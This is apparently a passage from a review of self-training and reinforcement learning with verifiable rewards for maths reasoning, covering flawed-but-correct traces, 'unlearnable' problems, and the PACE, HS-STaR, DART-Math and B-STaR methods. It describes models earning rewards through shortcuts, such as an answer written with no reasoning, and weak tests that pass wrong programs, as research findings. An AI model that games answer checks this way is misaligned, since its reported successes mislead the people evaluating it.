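Researchers had noticed the link with difficulty before anyone studied it in a training loop. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, introduced Minerva, a Google model trained on technical text, and read its solutions to problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems with five difficulty levels. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with flawed reasoning was:

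| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive share | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% |

The estimate for the whole dataset was 8%. All these figures are consistent with 20 right answers per level, which would make the 30% at level 5 six solutions. The levels also reflect how hard the problems are for people, not how often Minerva solves them.

Wang and colleagues studied the effect of giving a model more attempts, without any training. Their annotators checked Llama and Qwen models' solutions to problems from MATH and two harder sets, ignoring slips that didn't affect the answer. As the number of attempts grew, accuracy generally rose according to both the answer check and the annotators, but the gap between the two measurements never closed. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the share of false positives, meaning correct answers with flawed reasoning, was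 also higher on the harder sets.

False positives affected pass@N the most. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if even one of N attempts succeeds. Under the answer check, it counted many more problems as solved than when a separate reward model chose one of the N attempts, but the gap was much smaller when annotators judged the solutions. Much of pass@N's apparent advantage therefore came from false positives. A training loop that accepts any problem with at least one pass uses the same rule as pass@N.

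### Does ε stay constant?

Rao and colleagues assume that ε is the same for every problem, and compare this to a student who guesses at random on every question beyond their knowledge. They acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification, and conclude from it that almost all newly added traces will be false positives as the number of attempts grows without limit.

That conclusion relies too heavily on ε being the same for every problem. If ε were always 0.05, the model would reach the right answer in about one attempt in 20, or 13 in 256, even on a problem it could never solve soundly. It would almost never be right exactly once in 256 attempts. Yet Lewkowycz and colleagues found problems where Minerva's most common answer was wrong and only one of 256 attempts was right. They estimated that about 30% of those lone successes were false positives, so about 70% were sound. On these problems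 ε must have been well below 1%. So a rare success is suspicious only if flawed reasoning can easily reach the same answer.

Some developers have relied on this not happening in mathematics. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, say that a correct answer strongly indicates sound reasoning when there are many possible answers, as with numbers, though not for true/false or multiple-choice questions. A larger answer space does make lucky guesses rarer. But a numerical question can still hide errors if its answer depends on only part of the reasoning:

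- *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the case of a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the question asks for |x|.
- In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculates 3.32 instead of 3.85, and answers 3 either way.
- In another, a model has to find the last digit of a tower of powers of 24. It builds a tower of the wrong height, but the last digit is 6 for both towers.

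Wang and colleagues also show a Llama solution to an AIME problem that describes seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, without carrying out any of them. It then states the right answer, 245. A large answer space like this one makes a correct guess unlikely, but a model may have seen the problem before and remembered the answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the number of options is only part of the story. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the slip-through probability as

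ε = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance that flawed reasoning favours the right option anyway, for example because the others are obviously wrong. They trained two models by reinforcement learning on questions cut down to two options, so that a blind guess always had a 50% chance, and tested them on questions with ten. When the wrong option was the least tempting one available, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.4% and Qwen2 7B scored 39.9%. With the most tempting one, they scored 53.2% and 47.0%. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy and not the soundness of the traces, but the result fits their account of ε. It may also be one reason why the losses from AdaSTaR's diversity rule did not shrink steadily as the number of possible answers grew.

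*Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on the same mathematics questions with and without answer options, keeping its extended reasoning switched off. The model got 77.8% right with options and 52.6% without. If it could soundly solve 52.6% in either format, having the options led to right answers on about half of the rest. Some of those answers would be legitimate, since checking each option can be a valid method, so half is an upper estimate of ε.

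The effect on training seems smaller. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) reports that removing the answer options from the training questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 55.7% to 56.9%. A lower ε should have this effect, but removing the options also makes the questions harder, which could raise or lower accuracy for other reasons.

The clearest evidence that ε differs between problems of similar difficulty comes from programming, although there the check accepts wrong programs and not merely wrong reasoning. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests passes it every time, so the errors don't average out as random ones would. On tasks that Zhang had marked as leaky before training, the share of accepted programs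 that failed a stricter set of tests was 44 percentage points higher than on clean tasks, and leakiness was still linked to false positives after Zhang controlled for difficulty.

Yet this did little measurable damage. On new tasks, models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower than models trained with the strict tests, and Zhang could rule out an average loss of more than about 0.75 points. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so results could differ for larger models or longer runs.

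### What happened to accuracy

Rao and colleagues trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of traces for the same problem to make the accepted trace more likely relative to the rejected one. A reference copy of the model limits how far the trained model drifts. Each model made N attempts at each problem, and each problem supplied at most one pair. They ran four rounds and sampled 40,000 problems in each. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

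| Model | Before training | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.6 | 56.7 ± 0.4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 | 56.9 ± 0.0 | 56.9 ± 0.2 |

Going from 2 to 16 attempts lowered Llama's accuracy by a point and raised Qwen3 4B's by 1.1 points. Given the error bars, the gain is at least as clear as the loss. Qwen3 8B's accuracy barely changed, even though it trained on its late successes, which the human raters found flawed much more often than its early ones.

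Llama may be more vulnerable because it is weaker at mathematics, so more problems are hard for it. Some of its accepted traces are also very bad. In one trace, Llama was asked for 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. It calculated 2.42, wrote strings of unrelated words, and then answered 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places. But nobody has compared the false-positive shares of Llama and Qwen in this loop.

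Extra attempts have less effect under DPO, because a problem needs both a passing and a failing attempt to supply a pair. The first two attempts at an easy problem often both pass and so supply no pair, which means extra attempts bring in easy problems as well as hard ones. In the mixture of 100 problems above, the false-positive share rises from 10% at 2 attempts to 30% at 16 without this requirement, and from 22% to 30% with it.

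Sixteen attempts gave Llama about 16,200 pairs per round, compared with about 5,200 from two attempts. To separate the quality of the pairs from their number, Rao and colleagues also limited every run to 5,000 pairs. Llama then scored 21.3% with 2 or 4 attempts and 21.4% with 8 or 16. These scores are flat, although the paper describes a decline at 16 attempts. If pairs from 16 attempts were worse for training, Llama should have scored lower with them here. Its lower score in the main comparison may therefore be due more to the amount of training than to the share of flawed traces.

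Rao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the training data by replacing the known answer with 0 for 20% of problems, so that the check would accept only traces ending in 0. These traces have wrong answers, so they are not false positives in the usual sense here, but they become more likely with extra attempts in the same way. Llama produced a trace that matched the corrupted answer 4.3% of the time with 2 attempts and 28.1% of the time with 16. This is close to what repetition alone would produce: if each attempt has a 2.2% chance of ending in 0, two attempts succeed about 4.3% of the time and 16 succeed about 30% of the time.

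The run with 16 attempts per problem had more corrupted data but still ended up better. After four rounds, Llama scored 19.1% with 16 attempts and 12.7% with 2. Rao and colleagues attribute the collapse at 2 attempts to a shortage of training pairs, but corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, to about 3,700. They report no error bars for this test, so the collapse could also be peculiar to one run.

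### The cost of learning from rare successes

Rao and colleagues have another objection to rare successes, which would hold even if the answer check were perfect. Suppose training raises the model's chance of solving a problem from α to η. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, must then be at least

η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − α))

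This expression compares only the chances of a right and a wrong answer before and after training, so it is a lower bound on how much the full distributions over traces must differ. If the model succeeded once in N attempts, α is roughly 1/N and the bound grows like η log N. For a target of η = 0.9, it is 0.37 nats when N is 2 and 2.18 nats when N is 16. A large shift can make training unstable or damage other abilities.

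However, this shift comes from learning to solve a hard problem, not from finding the solution by repeated sampling. Any method that raises the success rate from 1 in 16 to 90% has to move the model at least this far. Rao and colleagues did measure more drift in Llama after training with more attempts, from 0.0031 with 2 attempts to 0.0071 with 16. But the 16-attempt run also trained on three times as many pairs, which could account for the difference.

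### Correcting failures instead of sampling more

PACE, the method that Rao and colleagues propose, makes two attempts at each problem and then tries to repair the failures.

1. If one attempt passes and the other fails, they form a training pair. If both pass, PACE skips the problem.
2. If both fail, the model receives a failed trace and the correct answer, and writes a new solution.
3. A gate strips the final answer from the new solution. The model then completes the remaining reasoning with greedy decoding, and the solution survives only if this leads to the correct answer.
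4. The surviving solution forms a pair with a failed trace.

Step 2 resembles STaR's rationalization, with the failed trace as extra help. With the gate, copying the answer into the last line no longer works. But the gate only tests whether the reasoning leads to the answer, so invalid reasoning can still pass. The trace that added 2 tickets to 2 dollars would pass, since anyone continuing from "2 + 2" would also write 4. Rao and colleagues acknowledge minor logical errors in one of their corrected examples, and did not have the human raters grade a sample of corrected traces.

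PACE scored 22.2% on Llama, 57.5% on Qwen3 4B and 57.6% on Qwen3 8B. It roughly matched or beat 16 attempts on each model, in about a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. Its lead over two attempts was smaller, at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 points respectively, and the Llama lead was within one standard deviation.

The gate seems essential to this small gain. Without it, Llama's accuracy fell to 21.0%, below the 21.7% it reached with two attempts and no corrections. When the model saw the correct answer but not its failed trace, accuracy fell to 18.0%. Both results support Singh and colleagues' decision to leave hinted solutions out of their loop.

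The rejected traces mattered even more. When Llama trained only to imitate the corrected solutions, without failed traces for contrast, its score fell from 17.9% before any training to 11.0%. STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning also train by imitation, so adding PACE's corrections to either method could make its results worse.

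## Hard problems that reinforcement learning fails to teach

A rare success on a hard problem is useful only if the model learns from it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (ICML 2026), Chen, He and Zhao found many hard problems that the model still almost never solved at the end of training, even though it had earned rewards for solving them during training.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics problems with GRPO, then sorted the problems by their pass rates before and after training.

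- Easy problems had a pass rate of at least 10% before training.
- Learnable problems started below 10% and finished above it.
- Unlearnable problems started below 10% and were still there when accuracy on separate validation problems stopped rising, even though some attempts had earned a reward.

They set aside the hard problems that never earned a reward. Like difficulty, unlearnability depends on the model.

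Each final pass rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 32 attempts. A problem with a true final pass rate of 15% would measure below the 10% cutoff about 27% of the time. To reduce this noise, Chen and colleagues trained each model three times and called a problem unlearnable only if it met the definition in all three runs. If the runs are independent, the 15% problem is mislabeled only 2% of the time. But a problem with a true pass rate of 5%, which does belong in the group, has a 21% chance of being wrongly excluded.

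The table gives percentages of the hard problems. The last column contains problems that were learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others.

| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No reward in at least one run | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 37.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 problems | 16.7 | 14.2 | 47.2 | 21.9 |

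The label "unlearnable" turned out to be too strong. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained the smallest model again on the problems that Chen and colleagues had labelled. Over five runs, the average reward rose by 11 percentage points per 100 training steps on learnable problems and by 3 points on unlearnable ones. In separate tests before and after training, the gain on unlearnable problems was 12 to 13 points, enough to lift the group's average above the 10% line. The replication used shorter traces and smaller batches, so it doesn't show exactly what happened in the original runs.

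The labels were also unstable. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 candidate problems and, applying the original rule to their five runs, classified 74 as unlearnable. When they instead excluded only the problems that earned no reward in any run, they classified 228 as unlearnable. The evidence that the group as a whole learns slowly is therefore stronger than the evidence for the label on any one problem.

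### Supplying more correct traces

Perhaps the model simply sees too few correct traces for these problems. Chen and colleagues tested this in three ways.

In the replay experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each problem instead of eight, but trained on exactly one correct trace and seven incorrect ones. If no new attempt passed, the researchers reused a correct trace from earlier in training, up to twice. This slowed learning on the learnable problems, but the model still came to do better on them than on the unlearnable ones. In another experiment, the model trained only on unlearnable problems, with 64 attempts at a time. Its average reward barely rose, even after many passes through the problems.

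Neither experiment shows whether the correct traces were too few or their reasoning was too poor. GRPO gives a large weight to the only correct trace in a group, so if that trace reached the right answer through bad reasoning, each replay strongly reinforces that reasoning. Larger groups may also just produce more of these false positives.

The third experiment used new traces from a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained the 0.5B model to imitate 800 of these traces, all with correct answers: 200 for unlearnable problems, 200 for learnable ones and 400 for easy ones. Pass rates rose on the easy and learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones.

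This suggests that flawed traces are not the only obstacle, since the larger model's reasoning was probably sounder than the small model's own. However, the researchers selected the solutions by their final answers, so some may still have reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Two hundred solutions may also be too few to teach such a small model difficult methods.

The replication gives another reason to doubt that scarcity fully explains the failure. Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 training steps per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable one, and the model still improved slowly on them.

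### Loosening the limits on training

GRPO usually includes clipping, which limits how far an update can shift the probability of each token, and a KL penalty, which penalizes moving the model away from its starting point. Either could reduce how much the model learns from a correct trace to which it assigns a very low probability.

Chen and colleagues found little sign of this. Correct traces for unlearnable problems were about as probable as those for other problems, and clipping affected all three groups at similar rates. Loosening the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty made no difference to the unlearnable problems. The researchers also found little evidence that updates from failed attempts cancelled those from successful ones.

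### How much one problem teaches another

The gradient of a correct trace lists the small changes to the model's parameters that would make that trace more probable. Gradient similarity measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, show why this matters for learning. Suppose a model takes one small training step on a trace with gradient g. The log-probability of another problem's trace, with gradient g′, then changes by approximately

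η · A · (g · g′)

where η is the size of the step and A is the score that the first trace received. The last term is the dot product of the two gradients, which equals their similarity multiplied by their lengths. If both gradients have length 1, A is 1 and η is 0.01, a similarity of 0.7 makes the second trace about 0.7% more probable. A similarity of 0.1 makes it only 0.1% more probable.

Chen and colleagues measured gradient similarity on 100 problems from each group. They had the untrained Qwen2.5 0.5B attempt each problem 1,000 times and averaged the gradients of the correct traces. Similarity between easy problems was high, typically above 0.7. Unlearnable problems had much lower similarity to every group, including their own, both before training and 50 steps into it. A model that practises easy problems therefore gets better at other easy problems, but it has to learn each unlearnable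 problem largely from its few successes on that problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has "flawed representations" of these problems.

Part of the difference in gradient similarity between easy and unlearnable problems comes from noise. Gradients averaged over only a few traces are noisy, which makes them look less alike. Hard problems have fewer correct traces, so their similarity is underestimated. Chakma and colleagues tested this on problems with at least 11 correct traces in 200 attempts. Similarity among easy problems was 2.33 times as high as among unlearnable ones when they used every correct trace, but 1.54 times as high when they used 11 per problem. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct traces for this test, and those were probably the easier ones. The noise should also matter less in the original study, which made five times as many attempts.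 A real difference seems to remain, but it is probably smaller than it first appeared.

### Grading the correct traces

Chen and colleagues then picked 100 problems at random from each group and collected reasoning traces that reached the right final answer. GPT-5-mini scored each trace for logical coherence and consistency, from 0 (completely wrong) to 5 (perfect).

Before training, the traces were best on the easy problems, worse on the learnable ones and worst on the unlearnable ones. In one unlearnable problem, a boy earns 1 dollar for his first hour of babysitting, 2 for his second and so on up to 6, after which his pay starts again at 1. The task is to find his total pay for 39 hours. He works six full cycles worth 21 dollars each and then earns 1 + 2 + 3 more, for a total of 132. The model also answered 132, but its reasoning was wrong. It added up the first eight hours and got 22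 instead of 24, added 11 dollars for each of two more hours, and multiplied the resulting 44 by 3 without giving a reason. GPT-5-mini gave the trace a score of 1.

A trace about the area of a trapezoid scored 2. It states a false rule about the lengths of the sides but applies the correct area formula with the correct height, which it never derives. So low scores cover both lucky arithmetic and partly correct solutions with missing steps. Calculating a false-positive share from them requires deciding which scores count as flawed.

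The gap widened during training. Scores on the learnable problems improved substantially early on, while many traces for the unlearnable problems remained poor even though their answers were right.

This measurement extends the evidence that accepted traces get worse as problems get harder, because both hard groups started below 10%. However, the groups weren't equally hard. In the replication, unlearnable problems gave a mixture of right and wrong answers less often than learnable ones, which suggests lower pass rates. By the probability argument in the previous section, a larger share of their successes would then have flawed traces, even if nothing about these problems resists learning.

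The gap also widens partly because of how Chen and colleagues defined the groups. They called problems learnable if the model came to solve them more often. If it did so by finding a sound method, the traces for those problems had to improve. A single model judge also produced all the scores, and it may have missed flaws.

### Easier practice and earlier training

To test whether related problems could help a model learn the unlearnable ones, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write five similar problems for each, along with simpler subproblems that together lead to the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers. The small model learned the subproblems faster than it had learned the original learnable problems, but this barely helped with the unlearnable problems they came from. Rewards on the unlearnable problems rose slightly after 60 steps, but this looks like overfitting, because the validation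 pass rate had long stopped improving by then and pass@16 had been falling since step 20.

Problems that look alike to a person can also have quite different gradients. One original problem is to find the positive integer x such that x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². GPT-5's versions include the same equation with 991² on the right, but the reported gradient similarity was only 0.30.

A curriculum didn't help either. The researchers trained a model without the unlearnable problems until it stopped improving, then trained it on a mixture of unlearnable problems and an equal number from the first stage. The first stage made the model much better overall but didn't improve its reasoning on the unlearnable problems. The model learned them no better in the second stage than in ordinary training, and validation accuracy dropped noticeably when that stage began. This result doesn't conflict with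 AdaSTaR's, which was an improvement in average test accuracy, but it suggests that strengthening a model first isn't enough to make its hardest problems teachable.

The most promising result came from mid-training, an extra stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. Two versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained on another 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) had higher gradient similarity between hard problems and the rest of the training set. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether reinforcement learning could then teach these models the unlearnable problems.

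### Do flawed traces cause the failure?

Flawed traces and slow learning occur together, but either could cause the other. Rewarding bad reasoning might stop the model from finding a sound method. Or the model might lack a sound method for some other reason, so its few right answers would come from bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which the model's poor internal grasp of the problem causes both the flawed traces and the failure to learn.

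In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) split MATH problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 3B on each subset. The copies trained only on the harder subsets barely improved on those problems. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly reuses what a model learned in pretraining and changes its internal representations very little, so it favours problems the model already handles well. This explanation doesn't involve flawed traces. In their tests, supervised fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations much more. It should therefore have had a better chance of teaching the unlearnable problems, but the 800 solutions from the larger model didn't do so.

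Their results may also explain an observation that Chen and colleagues mention only in a footnote. With longer training, rewards on some unlearnable problems suddenly rose while validation performance fell. The model might have memorized answers or found shortcuts that pass the answer check. But in the experiments on separate subsets, long training on hard problems also made the model forget easier ones, so a model could learn a hard problem properly and still do worse on the validation set.

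The closest evidence that flawed traces do harm comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time. The model had failed ten of these problems in all of its first eight attempts. Training on some of the ten improved its accuracy on other problems, but training on many of them reduced it sharply, sometimes to below its starting level. In the harmful cases, the rewarded traces often contained shortcuts or errors. For one geometry problem, the model wrote only the answer, 40, and earned the full reward. These results support a causal link between flawed traces and harm, but the researchers looked for flaws after they knew which problems had lowered accuracy, and training on a single problem gives each bad trace far more influence than it would in an ordinary run.

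A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same hard problems, with the same number of traces that reach the correct answer, but use traces with flawed reasoning for one copy and sound reasoning for the other. Chakma and colleagues couldn't examine the rewarded traces in their replication because they hadn't stored the text. The test would also need larger models and other subjects, since Chen and colleagues used only mathematics and models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

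## Choosing between borderline and very hard problems

A developer with a fixed number of attempts to sample might do best with borderline problems, which the model solves some of the time. One accepted trace takes about two attempts if the model passes a problem 50% of the time, but about 50 if it passes 2% of the time. At the 2% rate, the accepted trace may also well be a false positive.

*HS-STaR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a self-training loop for mathematics. In a pilot study, Qwen2.5 3B attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers sorted the problems by pass rate into easy (above 87.5%), borderline (12.5% to 87.5%) and very hard (below 12.5%). They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO, using eight attempts per problem.

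The copies trained only on easy or only on very hard problems did much worse than a copy trained on all the problems, while the copy trained only on borderline problems did 0.2 points better. When the researchers used the whole sampling budget on the borderline problems, giving each more than eight attempts, average accuracy reached 38.3%, the best result in the pilot.

### Estimating difficulty from three attempts

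The pilot made 100 attempts at each problem to sort them. This is far more than the training budget, which averages eight attempts per problem, or 60,000 attempts for the 7,500 new problems in each round. The full HS-STaR method instead sorts problems using an estimate that takes little compute.

1. The model attempts every problem three times. A process reward model, which is a separate model that scores each step of a solution, then rates the traces. A trace's score is the score of its worst step.
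2. A problem counts as easy if all three attempts pass and their average score is above 0.65. It counts as very hard if all three fail and their average score is below 0.15. All other problems count as borderline. (These thresholds come from the paper's appendix, and the main text has them the other way round.)
3. The borderline problems share the remaining attempts equally. Each gets (8 − 3) × 7,500 / B more, where B is the number of borderline problems. If half the problems are borderline, that is 10 more attempts each.
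4. For each problem, the best-scoring accepted trace forms a training pair with the best-scoring rejected one, the second-best with the second-best, and so on until either kind runs out. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The step scores help because three attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A problem with a true pass rate of 30% fails all three attempts 34% of the time. It still counts as borderline if the worst steps in the failed traces score at least 0.15 on average. With Qwen2.5 7B, the estimates were right more than 70% of the time for each group when checked against 100 attempts per problem.

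### Results with the same number of attempts

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, in percent. Uniform sampling makes eight attempts at every problem.

| Model | Before self-training | Uniform sampling | HS-STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 21.7 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.7 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.2 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

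A fifth model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, gained 1.2 points over uniform sampling on six benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues report no error bars, but all five models improved, which would be unlikely if the method made no difference. The uniform runs also used the process reward model to rank traces, so better ranking doesn't explain the gain.

However, equal numbers of attempts don't produce equal amounts of training data. Eight attempts at a problem with a 50% pass rate give about three training pairs on average, while eight at a problem with a 5% pass rate give about 0.4. HS-STaR's advantage may therefore come partly from having more pairs, not only from having more useful problems.

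Xiong and colleagues also tried other ways to spend the attempts left over after the first three, using Qwen2.5 7B:

| Problems that got the remaining attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Borderline | 47.5 |
| Easy and borderline | 47.2 |
| Borderline and very hard | 46.0 |
| All problems (uniform sampling) | 45.7 |
| Easy | 44.2 |
| Easy and very hard | 42.8 |
| Very hard | 42.2 |

Adding very hard problems to the borderline ones lowered final accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 points for adding easy ones. The very hard problems may have wasted attempts, or the model may have learned bad reasoning from its rare successes on them. Even the run that used all its remaining attempts on very hard problems finished above the starting accuracy of 40.9%. It's hard to tell which explanation is right without a run that stops after three attempts per problem.

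### How much HS-STaR filters the traces

HS-STaR keeps many rare successes out of the training data. A problem it labels very hard has no accepted traces, so it supplies no pairs. A problem with a 5% pass rate produces at least one accepted trace 34% of the time in eight attempts, but only 14% of the time in three.

The step scores offer little protection against flawed traces on hard problems. The number of pairs for a problem equals the number of accepted or rejected traces, whichever is smaller, so if fewer than half the attempts pass, every accepted trace enters the training data, however low its score. For example, if two of 13 attempts pass, the model trains on both. The ranking discards accepted traces only on problems the model passes more often than it fails, where accepted traces are the least likely to be flawed.

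Xiong and colleagues' results are good evidence that choosing borderline problems uses a sampling budget efficiently. But the researchers didn't check the reasoning in the accepted traces, so the results don't show whether those traces were sounder.

### DART-Math: more solutions to hard problems

A year earlier, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *DART-Math*. They found that MetaMathQA, a widely used set of generated solutions, had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest training problems in MATH. In response, they built two datasets of about 590,000 solutions each from the MATH and GSM8K training problems.

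The first dataset, Uniform, had a target of 40 accepted traces per problem. The second, Prop2Diff, had a target proportional to each problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems. A limit on sampling attempts left some problems short of their target.

DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a mathematics model already trained with reinforcement learning, generated all the traces. Other models were then trained to imitate them, so this was not self-training. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. The baseline dataset is the same size but was built by attempting each problem an equal number of times.

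| Model trained on the traces | Equal attempts | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Prop2Diff improved the two weaker models by 4.5 points and the two stronger ones by about a point. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little left to learn from these problems. Prop2Diff also lowered accuracy on the easier GSM8K test by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

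The comparison keeps the number of training examples equal, but not the number of attempts at solving problems. Tong and colleagues sampled about 150 million attempts, which took about 160 days of computing on one A100 processor. They argue that this only has to be done once, since many developers can reuse the data. But in a self-training loop, the model changes every round and has to generate new attempts each time.

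DART-Math and HS-STaR are therefore compatible. A developer who already has plenty of accepted traces for hard problems may benefit from training on them, but one with a fixed number of attempts may gain more from borderline problems.

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which a harder problem gets 12 attempts and an easier one gets four, instead of eight each. In GRPO, the model learns from a problem only when its group of attempts includes both passes and failures. If the pass rates are 5% and 50%, the chance of such a mix rises from 34% to 46% on the harder problem and falls from 99% to 88% on the easier one. The expected number of mixed groups barely changes, so the reallocation helps only if the model learns more from the harder problem.

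### Why a stronger generator can help

A problem that is very hard for the model being trained may be only moderately hard for a stronger model that writes the traces. Suppose the weaker model would write a sound trace 2% of the time and the stronger one 30% of the time. If the slip-through probability is 0.05 for both, the formula from Rao and colleagues gives a false-positive share of 71% for the weaker model and 10% for the stronger one. The share is lower because the stronger model writes far more sound traces, even though the answer check is no stricter.

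This advantage shrinks if more of the stronger model's flawed traces are nearly correct and so reach the right answer. With a slip-through probability of 0.17, its false-positive share would be 28%. The advantage disappears on problems that are very hard for the stronger model too. Prop2Diff collects the most traces for these problems because it measures difficulty by how often the generator fails.

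Some of those problems were extremely hard. With a limit of 2,048 attempts, a problem that yields fewer than 40 accepted traces has a pass rate below about 2%. If 1% of attempts are sound and 1% of flawed attempts pass, about half the accepted traces are false positives, no matter how many are collected.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning, but they did not measure how often the two differ. Still, Prop2Diff raised Mistral's accuracy on Olympiad problems from 8.7% to 14.7%, which suggests that most of the traces for hard problems did not teach the model bad reasoning.

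### B-STaR: adjusting the temperature and the filter

Raising the temperature also widens a sample, without changing which problems the model attempts. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, presented at ICLR 2025, adjust the temperature and the strictness of the filter as training proceeds. They give each problem i a balance score:

bsᵢ = min(nᵢ′ / n*, 1) · nᵢ′ / nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of traces that pass the filter, nᵢ′ is the number of distinct traces among them with right answers, and n* is the target number per problem. The first factor measures whether the model found enough right answers, and the second measures how well the filter selected them. If the target is four:

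- Two selected traces, both with right answers, score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Eight selected traces, six with right answers, score 1 × 0.75 = 0.75.
- Sixty-four selected traces, 16 with right answers, score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

Capping the first factor at 1 stops easy problems from raising the average just by producing ever more right answers.

For mathematics, B-STaR's filter takes a process reward model's score for the lowest-scoring step in each trace and adds 1 if the final answer is right. It keeps traces whose total is above a threshold, so a trace with a wrong answer can pass if all its steps score well enough. Every 500 training steps, B-STaR tries different temperatures and thresholds on a small set of problems and uses the combination with the highest average balance score.

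In B-STaR's mathematics run, the temperature started at 0.5 and reached 1.1 by the fifth of nine rounds, while the threshold fell once, from 0 to −0.1. Like AdaSTaR's curriculum, B-STaR therefore started conservatively while the model was weak.

With Mistral 7B, B-STaR reached 53.8% on GSM8K and 27.8% on MATH, compared with 46.8% and 23.2% for a similar loop with fixed settings. Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1% and 25.0%, so most of the gain on GSM8K came from temperature, while MATH benefited from both changes. With Llama 3.1 8B, B-STaR's lead over the best competing method was smaller, at 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

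Zeng and colleagues also found that the variety of equations in correct solutions fell sharply when the loop used only the answer check. Adding the process reward model prevented this decline. A filter that examines the steps can therefore preserve variety as well as remove bad traces.

However, the balance score counts false positives as successes, because a flawed trace that reaches the right answer in a new way increases nᵢ′ just as a sound one would. With only an answer check, the second factor is always 1, so the score favours whichever temperature produces more distinct traces with right answers, even if more of those traces are flawed. Zeng and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not separate right answers with incorrect steps from fully correct solutions.

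### Leaving out hard problems

Small models may benefit from training without hard problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on either all five difficulty levels of MATH or only the three easiest. Leaving out the two hardest levels raised the 0.5B model's accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% and the 1.5B model's from 36.6% to 38.4%, but made almost no difference to the 3B model.

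The 1.5B model even scored higher on the hardest level when it wasn't trained on that level (14.9%) than when it was (12.5%). Training on a random selection of problems from all levels, equal in size to the easy set, gave worse results than training on the full set. The benefit therefore came from the choice of problems, not from using fewer of them.

These tests gave each model only one attempt per problem. That measures how reliably a model solves problems, but not how many it could solve with more attempts. Training on easy problems can affect the two differently.

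### Overtraining on nearly solved problems

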